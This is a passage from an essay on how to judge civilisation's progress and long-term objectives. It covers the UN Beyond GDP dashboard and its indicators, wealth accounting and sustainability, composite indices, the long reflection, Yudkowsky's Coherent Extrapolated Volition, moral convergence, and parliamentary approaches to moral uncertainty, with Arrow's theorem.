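*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and proposes a dashboard with four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions, biodiversity |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, air pollution |
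| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

Most of the current-wellbeing indicators suit a welfarist, whichever theory of wellbeing she holds, since the theories rarely conflict in ordinary life.

The equity indicators are harder to classify. A welfarist can care how evenly wellbeing is shared, but some of the indicators also depend on who has what. Suppose two women earn £20,000 each and two men earn £40,000 each. If one of the women swapped incomes with one of the men, the ratio of women's pay to men's would rise from 0.5 to 1. But the four incomes would be the same as before, so if wellbeing depends only on income, anonymity implies that nothing has improved. One reply is that a pay gap is a sign of discrimination, which harms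 people in other ways. Another reply, which unlike the first requires giving up anonymity, is that equality between groups matters in itself.

Two of the foundational principles, human rights and respect for the planet, go beyond welfarism. The experts hold that the planet has value in itself as well as value for people. They also warn that no number can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances, and they want legal safeguards alongside the indicators. This treats rights as limits on what governments may do, rather than as a good to weigh against income.

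Welfarists can still support both principles, because people depend on rights for protection and on ecosystems for food. But Kaplow and Shavell proved that valuing nature for its own sake conflicts with the Pareto principle. The dashboard avoids this conflict only because it doesn't combine its indicators into a ranking.

### The capability approach

Lists of this kind draw heavily on the capability approach, which Amartya Sen developed and Martha Nussbaum extended. Under this approach, how well people are doing depends on what they are able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

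The approach explains why neither income nor reported happiness is enough. A wheelchair user may need more money than other people to get around the same city. Someone who has been poor and powerless all her life may have learned to want little, and so say she is satisfied.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about who should write the list of capabilities. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities, including health, friendship and living with concern for other species, and wants every government to secure a minimum level of each. Sen prefers to leave the list and its weights to public debate. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP takes a middle course by proposing a common core that each country can adapt.

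Most of its indicators measure what people have achieved, not what they could do. Healthy life expectancy, for example, doesn't distinguish a risky life that someone chose from one that she couldn't escape. The share of people who feel safe walking alone after dark is closer to a measure of capability, because it can include people who would feel safe but prefer to stay at home.

A list of minimum levels can identify societies where people have too little, but it can't rank two far-future outcomes in which everybody has far more than the minimum. To rank them, we would need to say how much further gains in each capability are worth.

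### What we leave behind

Nobody can survey people who haven't been born, so the experts propose measuring what those people will inherit: produced capital such as roads and machines, human capital such as health and skills, social capital such as trust, institutional capital, and natural capital.

The economic argument for this runs as follows. Let V be the total wellbeing, now and later, that a society can expect from its present stocks of capital. Let *p* be the amount by which V rises if we add one unit of a given stock, which economists call its shadow price. For small changes,

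change in V ≈ p₁ × (change in stock 1) + p₂ × (change in stock 2) + …

If the sum is positive, the society's prospects have improved, even though nobody has observed any future wellbeing.

Suppose a country fells a forest, sells the timber for £200 million, spends half on a railway and consumes the rest. GDP goes up. But if the standing forest would have provided benefits worth £150 million, the country has swapped £150 million of natural capital for £100 million of produced capital and is £50 million poorer. The result depends on the discount rate, since much of the forest's benefit would come late. A rate high enough to cut the forest's value to £80 million would turn the loss into a gain of £20 million. The values placed on the forest and the railway also depend on how we expect later generations to use what they inherit.

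Statisticians can't yet do this calculation for every kind of capital. The experts want common guidelines and a plan for introducing them worldwide over the next five to ten years. Until then, the dashboard relies on rough substitutes. It uses the share of people who say most people can be trusted to represent social capital, and confidence in the civil service to represent institutional capital. Effective propaganda could raise that confidence while the institutions decayed. The indicators also come in different units, so we can't add them up to see whether gains in one kind of capital make up for losses in another.

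### Can anything replace nature?

Economists disagree about whether such gains could make up for lost nature, even if we had the right units. On the "weak" view, sustainability only requires that total capital doesn't fall. Robert Solow argued that we owe later generations the capacity to live as well as we do, not any particular object. On the "strong" view, natural capital, or at least its most important parts, must not fall. Herman Daly pointed out that more fishing boats are no use without fish.

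A toy model shows why it matters whether boats can make up for lost fish. Suppose the catch equals the square root of the product of boats and fish, so 100 boats and 100 units of fish give a catch of 100. If the fish fall to 25 units, 400 boats will keep the catch at 100. But if the catch equals the smaller of the two numbers, it falls to 25 and adding boats cannot restore it.

Accurate shadow prices would reflect the difference, because in the second case an extra boat is worth nothing. We can therefore measure total wealth without assuming that machines can replace nature. But nobody knows the right prices near an ecological tipping point, and the formula works only for small changes. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP worries about a "sustainability mirage", in which growing wealth hides ecological damage, so it lists emissions and biodiversity separately.

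The two sides could settle the facts and still disagree. If a reef has intrinsic value, losing it is bad even if a machine could do everything the reef did for people.

### One number, several or none?

Suppose society X scores 0.9 for health and 0.4 for the environment, while society Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. The weights given to health and the environment determine which society is doing better.

| Weight on health | X | Y |
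|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The result also depends on how we combine and scale the scores. If we multiply them, using the weights as powers, Y wins at a 60% weight by 0.67 to 0.65. If statisticians instead set a more demanding standard for a perfect environment, so that both environmental scores halve, X wins even with equal weights, by 0.55 to 0.50.

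A dashboard lets us say that a society with 0.9 and 0.8 is doing better than both X and Y without choosing weights. But clear cases are rare when there are many indicators. If each of the 31 indicators were an independent coin toss, the chance that one of two countries led on all of them would be about one in a billion. Real indicators often move together, which makes clear cases more common, but rich countries tend to do well on health and badly on emissions.

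Lustig told governments in May that dashboards can't show whether overall wellbeing is rising when their indicators move in different directions. She favours a single measure to accompany GDP, but her group couldn't agree on one. Governments are also divided. Some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index, according to the United Nations summary of a September paper for the talks. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026), in *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, considers headline numbers critical because the existing alternatives to GDP are too fragmented to guide decisions.

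The experts described two candidates, one of which adjusts average household income for inequality. A simple version would use the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all. It would multiply average income by one minus the country's Gini, then divide by one minus a reference Gini. With a reference of 0.36, a country with an average income of £20,000 and a Gini of 0.30 scores about £21,900. A richer but more unequal country, with £22,000 and 0.45, scores about £18,900. If we used the income share of the richest 1% instead of the Gini, extra money for that group would not change the score.

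The other candidate starts from the same figure and lowers it when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. If the index only penalises shortfalls, a country above the health benchmark can't raise its score by making people healthier, which is hard to reconcile with the Pareto principle.

There are several ways to choose the weights. Statistical methods can extract them from patterns in the data, but this only hides the value judgements. Equal weights, as in the UN's Human Development Index, are easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or the public can debate the weights, but the answer will depend on who takes part. The experts' broader index would use people's own preferences, which researchers can estimate from surveys of life satisfaction, but later generations might value clean air or income differently from people alive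 now.

Governments could agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. Y is ahead whenever health gets less than four-sevenths of the weight, or about 57%. Governments that wanted to give health anywhere from 30% to 55% of the weight could all accept that Y is doing better. This compromise leaves some pairs unranked, but far fewer than a dashboard alone does.

### A short view of the future

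The dashboard covers a far shorter period than the other proposals for judging civilisation's future. Even its data on the present are often out of date. In early 2026, the latest figures were from 2021 for healthy life expectancy, 2019 for air pollution in cities and 2014 for the biodiversity index. George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme noted at a July meeting that safety and happiness can change from day to day, while climate and natural capital change over decades. He admitted that nobody has worked out how to build policy around both.

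None of the indicators measures the risk of human extinction. Deaths in conflict, for instance, may stay low for years while the danger of nuclear war grows. The current-wellbeing indicators are all averages, rates or shares, so they don't help us decide whether a future with more happy people would be better. They also don't count the suffering of animals. Biodiversity is a poor substitute for measuring that suffering, since an ecosystem can have many species whose members mostly live badly.

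The dashboard also evaluates one country at a time. Gray Molina described the new metrics as measures of national progress, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). A country could therefore improve its own air by moving dirty industries abroad. The experts want indicators for such cross-border effects but haven't yet produced any.

Even within a country, a measure can improve without progress towards the objective it is meant to track. One indicator is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road. A government can raise it by building roads, or by forcing remote villagers to move. If officials aim only to raise the indicator, forcing people to move counts as success.

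### Bargaining over the measures

Governments also have a stake in how they score on the new measures. According to the United Nations transcript of the first consultation in May, middle-income countries wanted the measures to inform who gets loans on easy terms, because their incomes can hide how vulnerable they are. Canada, Australia and New Zealand replied that other indices already serve this purpose. Russia worried that subjective indicators could lower a country's score and cost it financing. China opposed a single global model and preferred objective data and statistics from official government sources.

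Some of their objections are good regardless of who made them. Pakistan questioned why peace, human rights and respect for the planet should rank above everything else, and pointed out that counting conflict deaths is a narrow way to measure peace. It also objected to environmental indicators that might hold back the countries that had contributed least to global emissions.

Bargaining shaped the proposal before the formal talks began. Governments asked the experts not to create extra work for statistical offices, and nearly half the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. Reusing existing indicators makes the dashboard easier to introduce, and Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 to its own data. But the things countries can easily measure aren't necessarily the most important. The governments' plan to let each country customise its list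 could also allow some to leave out the indicators on which they do worst.

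## Reflecting before choosing an objective

Governments can't yet agree on how to measure progress in a single country, so they are unlikely to agree soon on an objective for the next billion years. Some philosophers think it is too early to try. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Our own morality may contain mistakes just as bad, and choosing an objective now could make them permanent. Perhaps people should first find out what they would want after much more thought.

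### What people would want if they knew more

One way to do this comes from AI research. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI. He thought any list of moral principles would leave out something important, and that programmers had no right to choose for everyone else. He proposed instead that the AI predict what humanity would want after learning and reflecting more, and act on the wishes people would then share.

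In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

1. **Extrapolation.** The AI predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had developed alongside everyone else. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became the person he wants to be, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
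2. **Agreement.** The AI looks for wishes that many people would share, and gives more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak or confused ones. Yudkowsky says that a firm 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a muddled 60%. For instance, if each of 60 people has a weight of 1 and each of 10 opponents has a weight of 8, the opponents win by 80 to 60.
3. **Action.** The AI acts on the shared wishes, but it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

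The AI should trust a prediction less if it could easily have come out differently, if the person's wishes contradict one another, or if the person would find the result incomprehensible today. If the predictions are too unreliable, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

Within two days, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of this, and he left both versions in the essay. He realised that a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He decided that if people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough, they should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. This protects humanity from the programmers' mistakes, but it gives a large majority even more power.

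### Whose wishes count, and what if they conflict?

Yudkowsky would include everyone alive when the AI starts and give the programmers no extra weight. He asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would ever adopt the other's values, but both might accept a procedure that includes all of humanity and lets people outgrow their errors.

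In his story, the terrorists accept because they expect everyone to see the truth of their religion after enough reflection. A believer who suspects that reflection would lead most people away from the faith has good reason to refuse. So the procedure appeals most to people who are confident that others will eventually agree with them.

Animals and future people have no direct say. If people alive today still didn't care about chimpanzees after reflecting, the AI would have no reason to protect the chimpanzees. Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees should get a say later.

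He also considers letting each person's volition govern only that person's own life, which would protect minorities. He objects that this choice would be permanent, because people who start with private domains would have no procedure for deciding anything together. If they started with a collective procedure instead, they could still decide to divide the world into private domains.

The collective version has its own serious danger. Suppose only 20% of people care about fairness, even after reflection. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since this would harm none of the people whose wishes count. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen but refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

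His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the AI. If the judge stops the AI, the programmers could try another definition of what humanity wants. His proposal would limit them to about three attempts, because someone who kept trying could pick the result they liked.

The Judge has to distinguish moral progress from moral disaster, which may be impossible for someone with present-day values. Yudkowsky himself imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that, so a Judge from 1800 could easily have pressed the off switch.

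People's extrapolated wishes may also not agree at all. In that case, Yudkowsky says, the AI should conclude that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense, and it shouldn't force an answer. He hopes for more agreement than that, partly because many disagreements are about facts, and partly because hostile wishes tend to cancel out. If Ana's people and Ben's people want to harm each other, each group opposes the other's wish. Wishes for both groups to thrive don't conflict in this way, so they add up.

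### Letting people do the reflecting

MacAskill and Ord would rather have people do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity. People first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, a period he and MacAskill call the long reflection. They start trying to achieve that future only after the reflection.

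Safety comes first because humanity has to survive to finish a long debate about its objective. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If every century were as dangerous, humanity would have about a one in 80 million chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to fall to about one in a million per year.

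MacAskill has suggested that 10 billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years, and has also mentioned a million years. Ord guesses centuries or more. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of the total, the same share as seven hours of an 80-year life. By Ord's estimate, humanity would also lose access to about 0.0002% of the reachable universe during those 10,000 years.

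In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord said that the reflection would be a public conversation for anyone who wished to join, and that many of us might have other projects. Participants might discuss whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common, and whether civilisations on different planets need a constitution to stop them fighting. Ord compares this period to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries while ordinary life went on.

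AI could help, but MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. He would have AIs offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements. This avoids relying on an AI's prediction of what we would conclude, but real people have to do the reflecting, and they may get tired, quarrel or lose interest.

### Keeping options open

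During the reflection, people would try to lock in as little as possible. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that this can't mean protecting every option, because some options, most clearly deliberate extinction, destroy others. He suggests making such choices very difficult but not impossible, for example by requiring a large supermajority, in case humanity one day finds good reasons to end itself.

Keeping options open seems useful whatever we eventually decide to value, but some objectives benefit from it much less than others. One might argue that people who prioritise preventing suffering should want humanity to survive, because wiser descendants could decide not to settle space if doing so would cause too much suffering. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, replies that if such careful and compassionate people are in charge, most of the worst futures have already been avoided.

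Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 50% chance that careful people will control the future and a 50% chance that indifferent people will. Settling space would cause 10 units of suffering under the careful people and 100 under the indifferent ones. If the careful people can call off settlement, expected suffering falls from 55 to 50. The option is worth having, but most of the expected suffering remains because the indifferent people, who would cause most of it, would not use the option.

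### A good place to stop on the way

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) introduces the more general idea of a viatopia, a society that isn't yet ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

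John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for similar goods that would help a whole society pursue almost any objective. His provisional list is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
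- a very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia also needs ways of steering towards the best futures. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, many kinds of future should remain possible, and the institutions that protect these conditions should be hard to overturn.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society. Plato's *Republic* and many later utopias look dreadful now, and MacAskill expects our descendants would feel the same about ours. Karl Popper attacked utopian planning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He thought people can't settle disagreements about ultimate ideals by argument, so planners who try to remake a whole society end up relying on force. They also change so much at once that nobody can tell which changes went wrong. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering",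 in which reformers look for the worst existing evils, try limited remedies and correct their mistakes.

MacAskill admires much about this approach but doubts it is enough when advanced AI could create many huge problems at once. He thinks that solving the most urgent problems one by one can't settle whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down to become wiser and safer, and that it may tempt us to take quick gains that harm the long term. Popper's method also depends on learning from mistakes, and Ord stressed to Fitch that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe.

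These are good reasons to look beyond the next problem, but MacAskill's list doesn't settle his example either. Speeding up AI might bring more abundance and knowledge, while slowing it down would reduce the risk of catastrophe. All of these are on the list, so we need to know how much each matters, and people with different objectives will disagree about that. Someone who thinks survival mainly prolongs suffering might even reject part of the list, because better technology would let people cause suffering on a larger scale.

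### Does today's agreement show that we share the same values?

All these proposals would be much more attractive if reflection led people to agree. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) concludes that, even under good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would both come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

People with very different moral views already want many of the same things, such as health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is only weak grounds for optimism that people share ultimate aims. As we saw with hedonism and desire theories, people who support the same hospitals today could disagree completely about which minds to create once they can design them.

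Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against the practice after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This source of agreement would disappear in a future society rich and secure enough for people to ignore their neighbours' opinions.

Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Longer reflection could move their views further apart. Two people who leave the same spot in directions that differ by 10 degrees are less than two metres apart after 10 metres, but 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Whether this analogy fits depends on whether moral inquiry has a common destination. If it does, people's views may converge, just as two people who set out in different directions to find the same mountain may end up closer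 together.

### Will moral progress continue?

Over the last few centuries, people almost everywhere have stopped defending slavery, women have gained rights, and democracy has become so widely respected that most dictatorships claim to be democratic. One might expect further reflection to continue this trend.

We are bound to approve of the trend to some extent, because it produced our own values. Forethought also suggests that the trend could easily have gone differently. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might think history had progressed towards authoritarian values. Perhaps liberal societies did well because they suited industrial economies, in which case their advantage could vanish when machines do all the work.

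Not everything has improved according to every moral view, either. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. On the total view, smaller families may also have been a great loss. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the US population would now be over a billion.

The strongest reason for caution is that past progress mostly helped people who could speak up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people who never exist can't object to not being created. A company could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never object to it. The answers to questions about these beings may determine most of the value of the future, and the usual pressure for reform will be missing.

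### Would people act on what they learned?

Forethought doubts that most people would act on what they would believe after a million years of careful thought, even if superintelligent advisers could tell them exactly what that was. For example, if you were buying your partner a birthday present and learned that, after enough reflection, you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy the present.

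People can also choose advisers who won't challenge them. Politicians already tend to pick experts who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a policy, not whether the policy's aims are right. Someone devoted to a religion or a nation might use a superintelligent adviser in the same way.

Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic either. According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give away only about 6% of that amount, or $50 billion. Most of them already have more than they could sensibly spend on themselves. This is weak evidence about how much people millions of times richer would give, but it counts against the idea that wealth alone makes people give.

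### Does agreement require objective moral truth?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, careful thinkers have something to converge on, as mathematicians do. But the truth might be strange and far from anything people now want. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs necessarily motivate us. If they are right, people who suspect that morality requires them to give up their wealth have a reason not to investigate. Other philosophers think we can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, in which case everyone might learn the truth and ignore it.

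If there are no such truths, it is less clear why people would agree. On the simplest form of subjectivism, an outcome is better, as far as I'm concerned, if I prefer it. Ana mostly wants Ana not to starve and Ben mostly wants Ben not to starve, so they will never have quite the same preferences. A more sophisticated subjectivist would ask what idealised versions of Ana and Ben would prefer. Whether those preferences agree depends on where Ana and Ben start and how they choose to reflect.

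Forethought argues that this leaves too many free choices. Suppose Ana and Ben both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure. They still have to agree on which experience is the most pleasant and which kind of mind produces it most efficiently. There are countless possible experiences, and no human has had most of them. Their methods can differ too. If Ana trusts simple theories and Ben trusts his intuitions about cases, she may accept the Repugnant Conclusion while he rejects it, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

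Even if two people are likely to agree on each moral question, they may not agree on all of them. If there are ten questions, and Ana and Ben have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. Real moral questions are connected, so this probably exaggerates the problem. Small disagreements also matter only if they would lead one person to choose a future that the other considers much worse. On an easygoing view, where most decent futures are nearly as good as possible, Ana could be quite content with the future Ben would choose.

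Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that our idealised selves can give us an authoritative standard. He worries, among other things, that the standard may be circular and that it may give no definite answer. Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circularity by starting from our present selves. He asks what we would consider wise if we knew more and thought faster, then repeats the question from there. Asking what we would consider wise if we were wiser would assume that we already know what wisdom is. He admits that different starting procedures might still lead to different stable answers, but says he wouldn't mind as long as the result was a good place to live. This attitude is reasonable if many outcomes are about equally good, but not if only a narrow range of futures is near-best.

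### The best case for convergence

Philosophy may be hard for us simply because our brains are bad at it. Bostrom compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are barely able to do philosophy at all. More intelligent thinkers might answer questions that we have failed to answer, and they would certainly make fewer factual errors. If two people disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, better evidence could resolve their disagreement.

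People who care about the distant future may also gain influence over time, because they save more and perhaps have more children. That could favour altruists, but it would equally favour patient fanatics and anyone who wants to enjoy great wealth in a thousand years.

The most promising possibility is that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that anyone who has such an experience tends to recognise that it is good. Humans, aliens and AIs could then all discover the same value, even if they began by looking only for what was good for themselves. Forethought takes this idea seriously but isn't confident in it. One problem is that the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and people may not want to change that much.

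Forethought suggests that human nature may be too vague to lead everyone to one precise view after reflection. If so, either something else leads even very different minds to agree, or humans will disagree with one another too. Forethought therefore considers the outcome many people expect, in which humans agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, less likely than it sounds.

Forethought offers a rough calculation against seizing as much power as possible for one's own values, even if human values will diverge. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might multiply it by 100, but would then gain only about a millionth of the value they could get by controlling everything. If very different minds will instead converge, and surviving futures achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 gains just as much. Forethought thinks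 a career devoted to survival could raise it by more than that. The comparison is less useful to people who already have a great deal of power, and they are the ones we should worry about most.

Forethought concludes that a future where some people find the right view and trade with the rest is more realistic than one where nearly everyone agrees. Ord doesn't rely on agreement either. He told 80,000 Hours that if ethics is just a matter of what people like, the long reflection should aim for the best achievable compromise.

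### Who would enforce the pause?

A long reflection requires people to avoid irreversible steps for centuries. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that this would be far more oppressive than its supporters realise. He points out that irreversible changes are common and often result from many small choices, so a government would need much more control to prevent them than to prevent nuclear war. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that people could keep up such a pause for 10,000 years without harm.

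Ord answers that we need to be confident only about the broad shape of what we want before taking each bold and potentially irreversible step. He hopes to achieve safety with the bare minimum of binding international rules. MichaelA adds that if humanity has become safe enough to begin a long reflection, it has probably already learned how to stop a small group from doing something disastrous.

These replies work well for sudden acts, such as launching thousands of probes to claim other galaxies, but less well for gradual ones, such as genetic changes to humanity, which Ord counts among the steps that call for caution. Suppose parents can choose slightly more obedient children, and most of them do. No single birth changes the course of history, but after ten generations there may be few people left who would object to a dictator. A government could prevent this only by regulating millions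 of private decisions. If it didn't, the people reflecting on what to maximise would have changed before they reached a conclusion.

### Could it last forever?

Hanson also worries that people would get used to a world of endless discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required 90% support, any group with more than 10% of the vote could prolong it indefinitely. But if a bare majority were enough, a temporary enthusiasm could lead to an irreversible mistake. A pause that expires unless people renew it would make permanent delay less likely, but it would also let a minority end the pause by blocking renewal.

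The harm of reflecting forever depends on the objective. On the total view, if humanity stayed peacefully on Earth and debated until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable, it would lose almost everything it could have achieved. If value has a low upper limit, the same future might be nearly as good as possible. The disagreements that led people to reflect would therefore also make them disagree about when to stop.

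The discussion itself could also go badly. When the interviewer Arden Koehler asked whether the long reflection would just look like politics, Ord accepted that today's public debate falls far short of what the reflection would need. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not a truce that reflects who happens to be powerful. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so catchy that merely considering them wins people over, and that these ideas might then discourage people from changing their minds again. More discussion would give such ideas more opportunities to spread.

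### Waiting already involves choosing

The reference article *Long reflection* describes a deeper objection, that humanity can't become safe without making the decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform. For example, a world government might reduce the danger of war, but someone would have to decide how much freedom it leaves and whose interests it represents, and that government might be permanent. The article concludes that it may not make sense to separate safety and reflection into two stages.

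Preparing people to reflect can itself favour some answers. MacAskill would like people to be more intelligent, more knowledgeable and better able to empathise, and thinks nearly every moral view would welcome this. But greater empathy might make people care more about preventing suffering and less about wilderness or heroic achievement. Someone who values those things could fairly complain that the debate was biased from the start.

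Yudkowsky accepts this point about his own proposal, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thinks the best that designers can do is avoid giving themselves special privileges and let later people correct their choices. Even then, a pause isn't neutral, but some pauses settle much less than others. A ban on claiming other star systems that expires after 50 years leaves nearly every objective achievable, whereas creating a permanent council that could decide which arguments people may hear would already settle much of the choice.

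## A parliament of moral views

People will have to make some decisions about the future before reflection settles what to aim for, if it ever does. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested how one person could act while unsure which moral theory is correct. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Ord, said this metaphor seemed to get things roughly right.

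In his example, you give a 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism, the theory that you should look after yourself. The utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues in return for getting their way on the one they care about most. You might then donate part of your income to research on existential risk and live selfishly in every other respect.

Under ordinary majority rule, the 90 egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so the egoists will make concessions to avoid a 10% chance of losing. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the risk of a less popular option winning by chance.

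*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea in more detail and lets delegates propose new options as well as trade votes. In its main example, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule against ever eating pork, which allows the linguine or the curry.

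If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because many delegates strongly object to the pie and some to the linguine, but none strongly object to the curry. They admit that the example doesn't include enough detail to prove this.

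### One uncertain person or a divided public

The same parliament could represent a public whose members disagree. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* points out that philosophers have studied individual uncertainty and public disagreement in separate research programmes. The seats also mean different things in the two cases. If Kira gives a theory 10% of her seats, she thinks it is probably false, whereas a view with 10% of the seats in a public parliament is held by 10% of people, who may be right.

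Kira's delegates are also imaginary, so she wrongs nobody by ignoring them. Real citizens who lose every vote can complain of unfair treatment, which is a reason to give them some influence even if their view is almost certainly mistaken. Kira can stipulate that her delegates believe in the lottery, but Newberry and Ord accept that real politicians would soon realise the lottery was not real.

### When majorities go round in circles

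Suppose humanity has to decide what to do with a group of distant galaxies. Option A is to fill them with copies of the happiest possible mind. Option B is to settle them with a varied civilisation in which some people suffer. Option C is to leave them wild. The weights in the table could be one person's degrees of belief in each moral view or each view's share of public support.

| View | Weight | Best | Middle | Worst |
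|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the total view | 40% | A | B | C |
| 2: variety and wild nature matter most | 35% | B | C | A |
| 3: preventing suffering comes first | 25% | C | A | B |

If the delegates vote on two options at a time, A beats B by 65 to 35 and B beats C by 75 to 25, but C beats A by 60 to 40. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner by putting their favourite to the vote last. If the delegates first choose between A and B, A wins and then loses to C, but if they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major defect of the parliamentary approach.

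Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem goes far beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher. The ranking of any two options must also depend only on how people rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one voter always prevails, meets both requirements.

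The example with the galaxies contains the core of the proof.

1. Suppose that views 1 and 2 prevail over view 3 whenever they agree. Both put B above C, so the rule ranks B above C.
2. If the rule ranks A above C, view 1 has prevailed alone, because the other two views put C above A.
3. If it doesn't, then B, which is above C, is also above A. View 2 has then prevailed alone, because the other two put A above B.
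4. Either way, one view has overruled both of the others on one pair. By the second requirement, it would do so whatever anyone thought of the remaining option. A further argument extends this to every pair.

By the same reasoning, any winning group in a larger parliament contains a smaller winning group, and so on down to a single voter. This is true even if voters have different weights.

Delegates may also gain by voting dishonestly. Kira can stipulate that her delegates are honest, but a public can't stipulate that its voters are. If delegates choose between A and B first and the winner then faces C, honest voting leads to C, the worst result for view 1. If view 1's delegates vote for B instead, B beats A by 75 to 25 and then beats C by the same margin. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every method of picking one winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards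 such dishonesty, if at least three options can win and the method is neither a dictatorship nor a lottery.

### Adding up scores

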